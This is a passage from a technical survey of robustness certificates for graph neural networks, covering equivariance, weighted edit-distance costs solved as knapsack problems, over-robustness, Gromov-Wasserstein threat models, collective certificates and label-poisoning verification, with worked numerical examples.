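Suppose a classifier decides whether a graph is a row by computing the sum of matrix entries $A_{12} + A_{23} + A_{34}$ and outputs "yes" if it is at least 2. The sum is 3 on the original row, and changing one link can lower it only to 2, so an ordinary certificate could correctly guarantee that the answer is robust to one counted change. The renumbered row is the same graph, at edit distance zero, but its sum is 0 and the classifier outputs "no".

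A network that reads the adjacency matrix as one long list of inputs can fail in the same way. For such a model, the ordinary certificate still holds for the numbering it was computed in, but the step $f(P \bullet G') = P f(G')$ is missing, so one would have to check the renumberings another way. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over randomly edited copies, can also lose equivariance if the random edits treat some nodes differently. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that a widely used scheme for graphs preserves equivariance because it flips each entry independently, with probabilities that don't depend on the node.

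The task must also not depend on how the nodes are numbered. If papers are numbered by publication date and the date helps predict the subject, renumbering loses information, and there is no reason to want the same labels for the renumbered graph. In that case, the date should be a feature.

### Nodes cannot come or go

The 2023 paper by Schuchardt and colleagues defines edit distance more narrowly than the definition used in pattern recognition. It fixes the number of nodes and allows only insertions and deletions of links and binary features, whereas Zeng and colleagues also allow nodes to be inserted, deleted or relabeled. The 2023 definition therefore excludes attacks that add a node, such as registering a new account in a social network.

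Graphs of different sizes can be compared by padding the smaller one with virtual nodes. A certificate could in principle cover new accounts in the same way, by including blank, unlinked nodes from the start. But the attacker would then have to add both links and features to a blank node, and neither polytope certificate for GCNs covers added links. Removing a node is easier to cover, because deleting all its links affects a GCN's predictions for the other nodes in the same way as deleting the node itself. Each deleted link counts as one edit, however, so removing a well-connected node can exceed the budget.

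Each certificate also keeps its own restrictions on the permitted edits, and unequal costs require changes to most of the calculations.

### When the right answer changes

Grohe distinguishes between graphs that are similar because one is easy to turn into the other and graphs that are similar because they share the properties that matter. Edit distance measures the first kind of similarity. This suits an attacker who can make only limited edits, but using a certificate also assumes that the edits leave the correct label unchanged, and a small edit distance doesn't guarantee that.

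Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often it fails. Real data has no answer key for edited graphs, so they generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes by a known random process. Each node gets features scattered around the average of its class, and it links to nodes of its own class about four times as readily as to the others. The settings imitate the Cora citation graph and give a node about four links on average. Because the process is known, one can calculate which class is most likely for a node in any edited graph. They then linked new nodes to members of the opposite class and recorded how often the most likely class changed:

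| Distance between class averages (standard deviations) | Best accuracy from features alone | Best accuracy with links | 1 added link | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 58.5% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

In the second row, three added links are enough to make the other class more likely for 47% of nodes, but a certificate against three added links would still guarantee their old label. Gosch and colleagues call it over-robustness when a prediction that was correct at first does not change even though the edits have changed the correct answer.

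Ordinary GCNs showed this fault. With class averages half a standard deviation apart and as many edits as the node had links, 30% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness under a deliberately weak attack, and 11% under a stronger one. On Cora-ML, the correct class after an edit is unknown. Still, GCN predictions for papers with a single link typically withstood more than ten changes by a weak attack. It seems unlikely that ten citations to another field should leave such a paper's class unchanged, though the paper's own words may justify some of this robustness.

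One remedy is label propagation, which lets the known labels of neighbours influence the prediction. Adding it to the GCN lowered the 30% to 21% without reducing accuracy. Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for a newly added node, accuracy and robustness don't conflict if robustness only requires a constant prediction while the most likely class stays the same. The polytope certificates require a constant prediction even when the most likely class changes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

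Comparisons between networks seem more reliable than the absolute figures. Ranking networks by ordinary robustness or by the corrected measure gave the same order under strong attacks, but could give very different orders under weak ones. Certificates guard against the strongest attack in the set, so their rankings are probably closer to those under strong attacks, as long as the bounds are about equally tight for every network.

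Schuchardt and colleagues reply that definitions based on the true label are hard to use, because outside synthetic data and studies with human judges, nobody knows how an edit changes that label. The effect of renumbering is known, and their definition accounts for it. This answers only part of the objection, since their definition still requires the label to stay constant under every edit within the budget.

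A better defence of keeping the label constant depends on what the edits are. If someone forges three citations in a database, the paper's subject hasn't changed, so its old label is still correct even if the forged graph makes another label look more likely. The synthetic experiment measures the best guess from the edited data, not the node's true label. But if a fraudster takes over an honest account and starts using it, the new links are real evidence that the account has changed, and a fraud detector certified to ignore them would miss the fraud.

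## How does the certificate change when different edits have different costs?

Plain graph edit distance charges the same for every edit, so adding three words to a paper costs an attacker as much as deleting three. Real attackers rarely face equal costs. A fraudster can easily create new links from an account they control, but may have no way to erase the record of an old payment. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* therefore gives each kind of edit its own cost:

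$$d(G, G') = c_X^+\, n_X^+ + c_X^-\, n_X^- + c_A^+\, n_A^+ + c_A^-\, n_A^- .$$

Here $n_X^+$ is the number of feature entries that change from 0 to 1, $n_X^-$ is the number that change from 1 to 0, and $n_A^+$ and $n_A^-$ are the same counts for the adjacency matrix. An undirected link fills two entries of that matrix, so adding or removing one counts twice. The weighted graph edit distance is the minimum of $d$ over all renumberings of $G'$. Because a GCN is equivariant, a certificate against $d$ also covers this distance.

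The older certificates fit this formula if every cost is 1 or infinite, with an infinite cost banning the edit. The 2019 feature certificate has $c_X^+ = c_X^- = 1$ and bans all changes to links. The 2020 edge certificate has $c_A^- = 1$ and bans all other edits. Doubling every cost and budget leaves the set of allowed attacks unchanged, so only the ratios between them matter.

In research on graph similarity, *GEDAN* (Leonardi, Orsi and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes equal costs, calling them "a restrictive and often unrealistic simplification". It trains a network to learn the costs from data, so that graphs with similar functions end up close together. These costs aren't meant to describe an attacker's effort, but learning them could help with over-robustness. If edits that tend to change the correct label cost more, fewer graphs for which the old label is wrong fall within the budget.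 However, such costs would have to depend on the particular atom or word, which four numbers can't express.

Unequal costs also make the distance depend on direction, because an insertion on the way from $G$ to $G'$ is a deletion on the way back. This matters for the 2020 edge certificate when the attacker has already inserted links into the observed graph. The certificate then covers deletions that undo the attack, so its deletion cost should equal the attacker's cost of inserting a link.

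### Packing a knapsack

When every edit costs 1, the attacker's best choice is to rank the edits by harm and take the top ones. With unequal costs, the attacker has a knapsack problem, which is to choose items of the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Let $V_{nd}$ be the value to the attacker of flipping entry $d$ at node $n$, $C_{nd}$ its cost, and $B_{nd}$ either 1 or 0, depending on whether the attacker makes the flip. The problem is to

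$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{n,d} V_{nd} B_{nd} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,d} C_{nd} B_{nd} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_{d} C_{nd} B_{nd} \le \rho_n \ \text{ for every node } n,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the global budget and $\rho_n$ the local budget of node $n$, both now measured in cost.

Computing the feature certificate requires solving this knapsack problem once for each limit on a hidden unit, where the value of a flip is how much it raises or lowers that unit's input. The problem must then be solved once for each rival class, where the value of a flip is its harm score.

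In the two-node graph, suppose deletions cost 2, insertions cost 1, and the global budget and both local budgets are 3. The attacker can now make one deletion and one insertion, or up to three insertions. Running the real network on every allowed input gives a worst margin of 1.5.

The limits come first. Unit 2 starts at −2, and adding feature 3 to both nodes raises it by 4 at a cost of 2. The remaining budget of 1 is too small for a deletion, so the upper limit is 2, as it was when the attacker could make one flip at each node. The lower limit is still −2. Unit 1 can fall from 5 to 2 at most, so it is always on. The relaxed margin is therefore the same function as before, $z_1 - z_2/2 - 0.5$, and the harm scores are the same too:

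| Edit | Cost | Harm score | Harm per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add feature 3 to $t$ or $u$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove feature 1 from $t$ or $u$ | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Remove feature 2 from $u$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Add feature 2 to $t$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking edits by harm happens to work here. The rule first removes feature 1 from one node and then uses the last unit of the budget to add feature 3, for a total harm of 4.5. But with a budget of 2, the same rule would stop after one removal, for a harm of 2.5, although two insertions would give a total harm of 4.

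### The exact solution for two costs

Knapsack problems are hard in general, but this one has only two costs, one for insertions and one for deletions. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann use this fact to solve the problem in two steps, extending the dynamic program that Jin and colleagues used for a limit on the number of link changes.

The first step is to consider each node separately. Let $\alpha_n(i,j)$ be the greatest harm from exactly $i$ insertions and $j$ deletions at node $n$. All insertions cost the same, so the most harmful $i$ insertions are those with the highest scores, and likewise for deletions. At node $t$, for example, $\alpha_t(1,0) = 2$, $\alpha_t(0,1) = 2.5$ and $\alpha_t(1,1) = 4.5$.

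The second step adds one node at a time. Let $s_n(\gamma)$ be the greatest harm from edits at the first $n$ nodes that cost exactly $\gamma$ in total. Then

$$s_n(\gamma) = \max_{i,j} \left\{\, s_{n-1}\big(\gamma - c^+ i - c^- j\big) + \alpha_n(i,j) \,\right\},$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the combinations that node $n$'s local budget allows. In the example this gives:

| Total cost | Greatest harm at $t$ alone | Greatest harm at $t$ and $u$ |
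|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The answer is the highest entry in the last column, 4.5. Subtracting it from the unedited margin of 5.5 leaves a bound of 1.0, which certifies the node. The bound is 0.5 below the true worst margin of 1.5, entirely because of the ReLU triangle.

The running time is proportional to

$$N \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{c^+} \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{c^-} \cdot \frac{\rho}{c^+} \cdot \frac{\rho}{c^-},$$

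where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\rho$ the largest local budget. With a global budget of 50, a local budget of 14, and costs of 1 and 2, that is about 120,000 steps per node for a single knapsack. A hidden layer of 32 units has 64 limits at each node, and each limit is a knapsack of its own. Schuchardt and colleagues say that only small budgets matter in practice because graph networks are so easy to attack. That is doubtful for features, since their own polytope certificates on Cora-ML extend past a distance of 50.

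### Allowing part of an edit

A faster method lets each $B_{nd}$ take any value between 0 and 1. The best strategy is then to select the edits with the most harm per unit of cost. At each node, the method sorts the edits by this ratio and selects them in order until the local budget runs out, taking only part of the last edit if necessary. It then pools the selections from every node, sorts them by the same ratio, and allocates the global budget in that order.

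In the example, the attacker first adds feature 3 to both nodes, for a harm of 4 and a cost of 2. The last unit of budget covers half a removal of feature 1, which adds 1.25 to the harm. The total harm is 5.25 and the bound is 0.25, so the node is still certified.

The bound must include the half removal, even though nobody can delete half a word. Without it, the total would be 4, less than the 4.5 that a real attack achieves in the relaxed network, and the resulting "lower bound" of 1.5 would be above the relaxed minimum of 1.0. On another graph, this mistake could lead to certifying a vulnerable node. Choosing whole edits in order of their ratio gives only one allowed attack, but including the partial edit guarantees the upper limit on the harm of all attacks that a certificate needs.

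The relaxation loses little when budgets are large compared with costs. All edits are whole except for at most one partial edit per node, caused by its local budget, and at most one more, caused by the global budget.

The greedy rule also works when every edit has its own cost. For example, deleting a word from a paper's title could have a higher cost than deleting one from its abstract. The dynamic program extends to that case in principle, but it would have to go through every combination of costs that fits the budgets. Schuchardt and colleagues use only the four costs in the distance.

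### The costs in the dual

The backward pass has no term for the budgets, so it stays as it was. In the formula for the dual bound, costs appear in only one place, the part of a flip's harm that exceeds its price:

$$\Psi_{nd} = \max\left\{ \Delta_{nd} - C_{nd}\,(\kappa_n + \lambda),\ 0 \right\}, \qquad C_{nd} = \begin{cases} c_X^+ & \text{if } X_{nd} = 0, \\ c_X^- & \text{if } X_{nd} = 1. \end{cases}$$

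Here $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost anywhere in the graph, and $\kappa_n$ is the surcharge at node $n$. (They take over from $\rho$ and $\eta_n$ in the 2019 dual, because $\rho_n$ now stands for the local budget.) An edit that costs 2 pays the price twice. The most the attacker can take from the margin is

$$\sum_{n,d} \Psi_{nd} + \sum_n \rho_n \kappa_n + \varepsilon \lambda .$$

This is still valid because an allowed attack never costs more than $\rho_n$ at node $n$ or $\varepsilon$ in total. The costs also help determine the limits $R$ and $S$, and therefore the slopes and penalties of the unstable units.

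The greedy rule supplies the best prices. $\lambda$ is the lowest harm per unit of cost among the edits that receive any of the global budget. If $o_n$ is the lowest such ratio among the edits at node $n$ that receive any of its local budget, then

$$\kappa_n = \max(0,\ o_n - \lambda).$$

In the example, the half removal is the last edit to receive any budget, so $\lambda = 1.25$. The lowest ratio at each node is also 1.25, so both surcharges are zero. The two insertions each exceed their price by 0.75, which contributes 1.5, and the budget of 3 contributes $3 \times 1.25 = 3.75$. The total is 5.25, the same as before.

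The rule for $\lambda$ assumes that the attacker can spend the whole global budget, which is false if the local budgets are too small. With local budgets of 1 and a global budget of 3, the attacker can only add feature 3 to each node, for a total cost of 2. The published rule sets $\lambda$ to 2, and the bound is −0.5. Setting $\lambda$ to zero instead makes each surcharge 2 and the bound 1.5. The first bound is still valid, but only the second certifies the node.

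### The worst attack is no longer binary

In Zügner and Günnemann's certificate, allowing fractional features does not loosen the bound when costs are equal and slopes are fixed. It can loosen the bound when costs are unequal, as the half deletion shows.

The loss can occur twice, because the limits on the hidden units are knapsacks too. If the greedy rule computes the upper limit of unit 2, the attacker adds feature 3 to both nodes and then half-removes feature 1, which raises the unit by another 0.5. The upper limit becomes 2.5 instead of 2. The upper line of the triangle changes to $\frac{5}{9}(z_2 + 2)$, and the harm scores rise to about 2.11 for adding feature 3 and 2.56 for removing feature 1. The four possible combinations give these bounds on the margin:

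| Upper limit of unit 2 | Final knapsack with whole edits | Final knapsack with partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (whole edits) | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 (partial edits) | 0.83 | 0 |

The true worst margin is 1.5 in every case. The last entry is exactly zero, and a certificate requires a positive bound, so the node stays undecided. Solving only the final knapsack exactly would certify it. The final step takes one knapsack per rival class, while the limits take dozens at every node, so solving the final step exactly tightens the bound with fairly little extra computation.

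The value of 0.25 is lower than the full linear program's minimum of 0.5. Two insertions and half a deletion bring $z_2$ to 2.5, but the triangle for a limit of 2 ends at $z_2 = 2$, so the full program excludes this point. The dual formula allows it because it uses only the upper line of the triangle, which continues past the corner. If the limit also allows for partial edits, $z_2$ can reach 2.5 in both calculations and they agree.

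The 2023 experiments allowed partial edits in both the limits and the dual, so solving the knapsack problems exactly might certify somewhat more nodes than Schuchardt and colleagues report.

Partial edits also complicate the search for a counterexample, because one has to either drop the partial edit first or take the attack from the dynamic program, which records the edits behind each entry of its table. In the example, both attacks leave a real margin of 1.5. Schuchardt and colleagues tested attacks on GCNs only with both costs equal to 1, so their results don't show how many of the uncertified nodes are vulnerable when costs differ.

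### Costs in the other certificates

The 2020 edge certificate needs the smallest change, because only edge deletions have a finite cost. If each deletion costs 2, a local budget of 5 and a global budget of 10 allow at most two deletions at a node and five in total. The original method of Zügner and Günnemann therefore applies with $q = 2$ and $Q = 5$. Schuchardt and colleagues refer to the 2020 experiments instead of running new ones.

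They also extended an interval certificate that Yang Liu, Jiaying Peng and two co-authors published in 2020. It uses interval arithmetic through every layer to bound the class scores, and certifies a node if the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest. The attacker's edits enter only in the first layer, so the knapsack replaces the ranking there and the bounds for later layers are computed as before.

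When edits have different costs, choosing which links to change at each node in Bojchevski and Günnemann's PageRank certificate becomes a small knapsack problem. The extended method solves it by dynamic programming and allows only whole edits, so the result is still a graph and the certificate remains exact under local budgets. For a global budget, the relaxed linear program multiplies each change by its cost before adding them.

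The graph classifier of Jin and colleagues is harder to adapt because it divides each node's contribution by the node's degree. Insertions raise the degree and deletions lower it, so a single count of changes isn't enough. The extended method tabulates the worst contribution for every pair of $i$ insertions and $j$ deletions in a row. Once $i$ and $j$ are fixed, the new degree is the old one plus $i - j$, and the worst links can again be found by sorting. Self-loops have infinite cost, since the network adds them whatever the attacker does. A second dynamic program combines the rows within the global budget, and the multipliers that make the attack symmetric work as before. Training a classifier and certifying it at 100 budgets is slow, taking 1.2 hours on MUTAG (188 molecular graphs) and 48.1 hours on PROTEINS (1,113 graphs).

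### What unequal costs revealed in 2023

Schuchardt and colleagues varied the costs for GCNs with one hidden layer of 32 units. They trained the networks in the ordinary way on 20 labelled papers per class, with five random seeds. The local budget was 1% of the number of word features, or about 14 on their version of Cora-ML and 37 on Citeseer.

On Citeseer, with a deletion cost of 1 and a total distance of 25, the average certified accuracy was 6.6% when insertions also cost 1 and 23.4% when they cost 4. Raising the cost of deletions had no noticeable effect. The pattern was the same on Cora-ML, with less variation between seeds.

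Raising the cost of insertions can only shrink the set of allowed attacks, so a stronger certificate is expected. At a cost of 4, a budget of 25 allows six insertions instead of 25. Raising the cost of deletions makes no difference, so the worst attacks in the relaxed network must consist almost entirely of insertions. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that this agrees with earlier attacks on graph networks, in which insertions also worked better. One likely reason is that a paper uses only a small part of the vocabulary, so the attacker has many more words to add than to remove.

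With the interval certificate, raising either cost on its own made no noticeable difference, which Schuchardt and colleagues attribute to the looseness of the intervals. On Cora-ML, the interval method certified no prediction beyond a distance of 10, while the polytope method certified some beyond 50. The interval method was about eight times faster on that dataset, taking 1.2 minutes to train and certify at 100 budgets.

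For changes to links, the PageRank certificate also gained more when insertions cost more than when deletions did. Raising the cost of insertions from 1 to 4 almost tripled the certified accuracy in some cases, while the same increase for deletions added at most 2.9 percentage points on Citeseer. Part of the larger gain may be a threshold effect, because this experiment had only local budgets, and a budget of 3 at a node rules out any insertion there that costs 4.

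The graph classifiers behaved differently. On PROTEINS, at the same global budget, certified accuracy was 61.2% when deletions cost 4 and insertions 1, but 55.6% when those costs were swapped. Raising the cost of deletions thus protected this network more than raising the cost of insertions. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the different task, an architecture that pools information from the whole graph, and denser graphs. In Cora-ML and Citeseer, only 0.14% and 0.08% of the possible links exist, so an attacker has few links to delete.

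The local budgets suggest that these two figures compare an attacker who can only add links with one who can only delete them. The budgets followed the rule of Jin and colleagues at attack strength 3, which gives the best-connected nodes a budget of 3 and all others 3 or less, so an edit that costs 4 is impossible at every node. Raising the higher cost to 40 would give the same figures. The comparison shows that deletions were the more harmful kind of edit for this network, but not how the certificates respond to a moderate difference in cost.

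### Words and links at the same time

The weighted distance adds up changes to words and links, so it could describe an attacker who splits one budget between them. None of these polytope certificates covers that attacker, because each allows changes only to words or only to links. Bojchevski and Günnemann named joint changes as future work in 2019, and *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* noted in 2024 that each of the earlier certificates required a specific type of perturbation.

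A node's prediction can be certified against word changes and link removals separately and still change when both are made together. Suppose the prediction has a margin of 1, the worst word change lowers it by 0.6, and the worst link removal also lowers it by 0.6. The prediction stays the same under either edit alone, but if the effects add up, the two together lower the margin to −0.2.

The first layer makes a joint certificate for feature and edge changes difficult because it computes $\hat A X W$. The feature certificate fixes $\hat A$ and the edge certificate fixes $X$, so in both cases the expression is linear in what the attacker controls. If both can change, the expression contains products of two variables, and even bounding the first hidden layer is no longer a simple knapsack problem. The edge certificate already has to handle such products in its second layer, but a joint certificate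 would have many more, one for each word of each neighbour.

More recent methods do cover joint attacks, in other ways. The exact verifier of Liu and colleagues lets the attacker add and delete links and also change every feature within a given range. Link changes have a global and a local budget, but feature changes count towards neither, so changing features doesn't reduce the number of links the attacker can change. The verifier supports networks that take the sum, mean or maximum over neighbours, and doesn't use the GCN's normalisation. *AGNNCert*, which takes a vote over parts of the graph, certified some node classifications against up to 200 arbitrary link changes, and some graph classifications against up to 25. One of its two variants also counts changed nodes towards the same total.

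These methods still count link changes equally, as do two other recent ones. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* tests insertions and deletions together, with budgets of up to five changes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* combines changed training labels and changed links into a single distance, where each changed label, inserted link or deleted link counts as 1. Redirecting a link counts as 2 because it is a deletion and an insertion.

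The verifier of Liu and colleagues would need only a small addition to handle unequal link costs. It represents each possible link change by a variable that is 0 or 1 and requires the sum of these variables to stay within the budget. Multiplying each variable by its cost keeps this constraint linear. The solver allows only whole edits, so it can't delete half a link.

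## Which other attackers can optimisation-based certificates cover?

Most of the certificates so far add up an attacker's edits, protect one prediction at a time and assume that the attack happens after training. Others drop one of these assumptions but still write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem and bound its result.

### Limiting how much the graph changes shape

In the earlier row of four nodes, with links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, adding the link 1–4 makes a ring, adding 1–3 makes a triangle with one node hanging off it, and removing 2–3 cuts the row in half. Each is a single edit, but they change the shape of the graph by very different amounts. *Certifying Robust Graph Classification under Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Threats* (Jin, Yu and Zhang, 2022) limits the change in shape as well as the number of edits.

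Their measure starts from the resistance distances between nodes within each graph. The resistance distance between two nodes is the electrical resistance between them when every link is a one-ohm resistor. In the row, this equals the number of steps, so the two ends are at distance 3. In the ring, current between the same two nodes can flow both ways round, so their distance falls to 0.75.

Let $D$ hold the distances in the original graph and $C$ those in the edited one. The Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy, which comes from the theory of optimal transport, looks for the matching of nodes that makes the two sets of distances agree best:

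$$\mathrm{GW}(C,D) = \min_P \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j,p,q} (C_{ij}-D_{pq})^2\, P_{ip}P_{jq}.$$

If $P$ is a permutation matrix, it pairs each node with exactly one node of the other graph. The definition also allows soft matchings, where the entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1. Node 1 could then go 70% to one node and 30% to another. For the row of four nodes, the discrepancies are:

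| Change | Links changed | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Renumber the nodes | Up to 6 | 0 |
| Add 1–3 or 2–4 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Add 1–4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Remove any link | 1 | Infinite |

Removing any link disconnects the row, and no current flows between disconnected nodes. With a budget of one link and a discrepancy of at most 0.6, the attacker can produce three graphs, including the original, instead of seven.

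An equivariant model's guarantee for graph edit distance extends to all renumbered copies of the graphs already covered, without computing a distance. Jin, Yu and Zhang instead add the discrepancy as a constraint inside the optimisation problem. Because they also keep the local and global budgets, the constraint removes graphs from the threat model, and any prediction that is robust under the budgets alone stays robust with the constraint added. The constraint helps only with graphs where the perturbations that could change the prediction also change the graph's shape a lot.

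### A convex lower bound on the discrepancy

Finding the best matching is a nonconvex problem, and the usual solvers stop at a local minimum, which can overestimate the discrepancy. To be safe, a certificate needs a lower bound, because an overestimate could exclude graphs that the attacker is allowed to produce.

Permutation matrices are exactly the matrices that are orthogonal ($P^\top P = I$), have no negative entries, and have rows and columns that sum to 1. Ordinary soft matching drops the orthogonality requirement. The earlier paper *Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein Discrepancy with Efficient Lower Bound* (2022) keeps it and allows negative entries instead. Negative matching weights have no obvious meaning, but allowing them makes it possible to compute a lower bound from eigenvalues and singular values in about $n^3$ operations. In the small example, the orthogonal discrepancy between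 the row and the ring is only slightly lower, at 0.88 instead of 0.91.

That bound is not convex in $C$, so Jin, Yu and Zhang replace it with

$$\Omega(C) = \frac{1}{n^2}\max_R \Big\{ \mathrm{tr}(R^\top C) - \tfrac14\|R\|_F^2 - \tfrac{1}{n^2}s_R s_D - \bar q(R,D) \Big\}.$$

Here $s_R$ and $s_D$ are the sums of the entries of $R$ and $D$, and $\bar q$ is computed from eigenvalues and singular values. For each $R$, the expression is a linear function of $C$ that never exceeds the orthogonal discrepancy. The maximum of such functions is convex and still a lower bound.

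One nonlinear step remains, because resistance distances come from inverting a matrix built from the links. The idea is easiest to see with positive numbers instead of matrices. The expression

$$xy - 1 - \log x - \log y$$

is never negative, and it is zero only when $y = 1/x$. Requiring it to be at most zero is therefore the same as requiring $y$ to be the inverse of $x$. The logarithmic terms are already convex, so only the product $xy$ needs a linear lower bound. The matrix version uses logarithms of determinants. It does for matrix inversion what the triangle does for the ReLU, although the resulting region has curved sides and is not a polytope.

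The certificate then minimises a convex lower bound on the margin over this region, using the bound from the 2020 method for graph classifiers. It left fewer than 20% of MUTAG's molecular graphs undecided when the attacker could change up to ten links, at most one per node. The classifier had a single graph convolution without a ReLU. Its accuracy was about 67%, only two percentage points higher than that of a network that ignored the links.

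The method also needs connected graphs and covers only changes to links. Choosing the budget is a more basic difficulty. People who run a database may know how hard it is to forge a link, but it is much less clear how hard it is for an attacker to cause a discrepancy of 1. The constraint makes most sense for an attacker who must preserve the graph's overall shape to avoid detection.

### One graph, many targets

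If a certificate fails for 500 papers at a global budget of 10, an attacker still can't necessarily change all 500 predictions. The attacker must use the same edited graph for every paper, and the ten edits that change one paper's label may be far from another paper in the graph. Certifying each paper separately and adding up the results ignores this, because it lets the attacker use a different graph for each.

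Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, gave the first certificate for an attacker who wants to change as many predictions as possible with one graph. It takes single-node certificates as input. For word changes, all it needs to know about node $n$ is $p_n$, the smallest global budget at which that node's certificate fails, and which nodes lie within its reach (two hops for a two-layer GCN). Let $b_i$ be the number of changes at node $i$, and let $\psi^{(n)}_i$ be 1 if node $i$ is within reach of node $n$ and 0 otherwise. For a set $\mathbb{T}$ of target nodes, the program is

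$$\text{minimise} \quad |\mathbb{T}| - \sum_{n \in \mathbb{T}} t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \psi^{(n)}_i b_i \ge p_n t_n, \qquad \sum_i b_i \le Q,$$

where the $b_i$ are nonnegative whole numbers and each $t_n$ is 0 or 1. The attacker can set $t_n$ to 1, which counts node $n$ as lost, only after making at least $p_n$ changes within its reach.

For example, suppose nodes $u$, $v$ and $w$ lose their certificates at budgets of 2, 3 and 4, and $Q = 4$. Separate certificates guarantee none of the three nodes, since each certificate fails at a budget of 4 or less.

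| Reach of the three nodes | Worst shared attack | Predictions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Changes one label, since any two would need at least 5 edits | 2 |
| $u$ and $v$ share a neighbour | Makes 3 edits at that neighbour and changes both labels | 1 |

The program doesn't identify which two predictions survive in the first row. It also treats any three edits at the shared neighbour as enough to defeat both $u$ and $v$. But the prediction for $u$ might change only if a word is added, and the prediction for $v$ only if the same word stays absent, so the true number of survivors could be higher.

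Solving the program with whole numbers is slow. In one test on Cora, the time grew from under a second to 94 hours as the number of deleted words increased. In their experiments, Schuchardt and colleagues therefore let $t_n$ and $b_i$ take fractional values, which turns the program into a linear one. In the first row of the table, the attacker could then change $u$ completely and $v$ by two thirds, leaving 1.33 predictions unchanged. The number of unchanged predictions must be whole, so the guarantee is still 2. Where they could compute both versions, the certified shares differed by at most 4.3%.

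On Citeseer, the average certifiable budget rose from 17 to 971 words with Zügner and Günnemann's feature certificate as the input and at most 21 added words per paper. It rose from 7 to 352 with randomised smoothing as the input and deleted words instead of added ones. Each linear program took less than half a second.

These averages weight each budget by the share of nodes certified at that budget, so a long tail of large budgets with few certified nodes raises them a lot. The version of Citeseer used here has 2,110 papers, so 971 added words is less than one for every two papers. The collective guarantee is strong mainly because an attacker who wants to change many labels has to spread the budget across the graph. It is no stronger for a single paper, because with one target the program reduces to the original certificate.

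Improving the single-node certificates still helps. Chen and colleagues put their tighter bounds into the same program and certified more nodes than with the dual bounds. On Citeseer, neither single-node method certified any nodes beyond a budget of 150, but the collective certificate still protected some. They also found that Cora had more single-node certificates than Citeseer, but the collective certificate did much better on Citeseer, which they suspect is due to the graphs' structure.

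The program can also handle word and link deletions at once, with a separate budget for each, if the single-node certificate covers both, as randomised smoothing does. It can also easily limit how many nodes the attacker controls, even if the single-node certificate has no such limit.

Added links can put any paper within reach of any other, and the collective certificate is then no better than a simple count. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, for attackers who add new nodes with arbitrary features and a limited number of links each. Their randomised smoothing deletes nodes and links at random, so messages from injected nodes often don't arrive. They assume that any message that does arrive changes the prediction, bound the probability that one arrives, and use a linear program to place the new links as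 harmfully as possible. On Citeseer, with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, the certified share was 81.2%, compared with 0% for separate certificates.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) covers models in which every part of the input influences a prediction, but some parts only slightly. It uses different random noise for each prediction and includes the 2021 guarantee as a special case.

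### Flipping the training labels

An attacker who corrupts the training labels changes the network's weights. Certifying a prediction against this attacker means showing that training on any allowed set of labels would lead to the same prediction. This is an optimisation problem with another one inside it, because the weights come from minimising a loss.

For an ordinary network, the inner problem is too complicated to work with directly. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a simpler problem that is equivalent when the hidden layers are infinitely wide. Training such a network depends only on its neural tangent kernel, a table of numbers $K_{ij}$. Each entry is the average, over random starting weights, of the inner product between the gradients of the outputs at nodes $i$ and $j$. Roughly, it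 measures how much a training step on node $j$ moves the output at node $i$. The kernel depends on the features, the links and the architecture, but not on the labels, so flipping labels leaves it unchanged.

With a hinge loss and two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the infinitely wide network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier. Its score for node $t$ is

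$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, \alpha_i K_{ti},$$

where the sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes and the sign of $p_t$ gives the class. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$, which lie between 0 and a constant $C$. This training problem is convex, so simple conditions describe its solution exactly. Let $s_i = y_i p_i$ be the margin on labelled node $i$. Then

$$\alpha_i = 0 \ \text{ requires } s_i \ge 1, \qquad 0 < \alpha_i < C \ \text{ requires } s_i = 1, \qquad \alpha_i = C \ \text{ requires } s_i \le 1.$$

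A node that the classifier gets right by a wide margin has no influence, while one it gets wrong has the maximum influence.

The certificate replaces the inner problem with these conditions. For each labelled node, it has one yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker flips the label and two more to indicate which condition applies. The conditions contain products such as $y_i\alpha_i$, but linear inequalities can describe them exactly because $y_i$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$. In the edge certificate, both factors vary continuously, so linear inequalities only approximate the products. The label-flipping problem is then a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If its minimum is positive for a node the classifier puts in class $+1$, no allowed set of flips changes the prediction, and if it is negative, the solution is a working attack.

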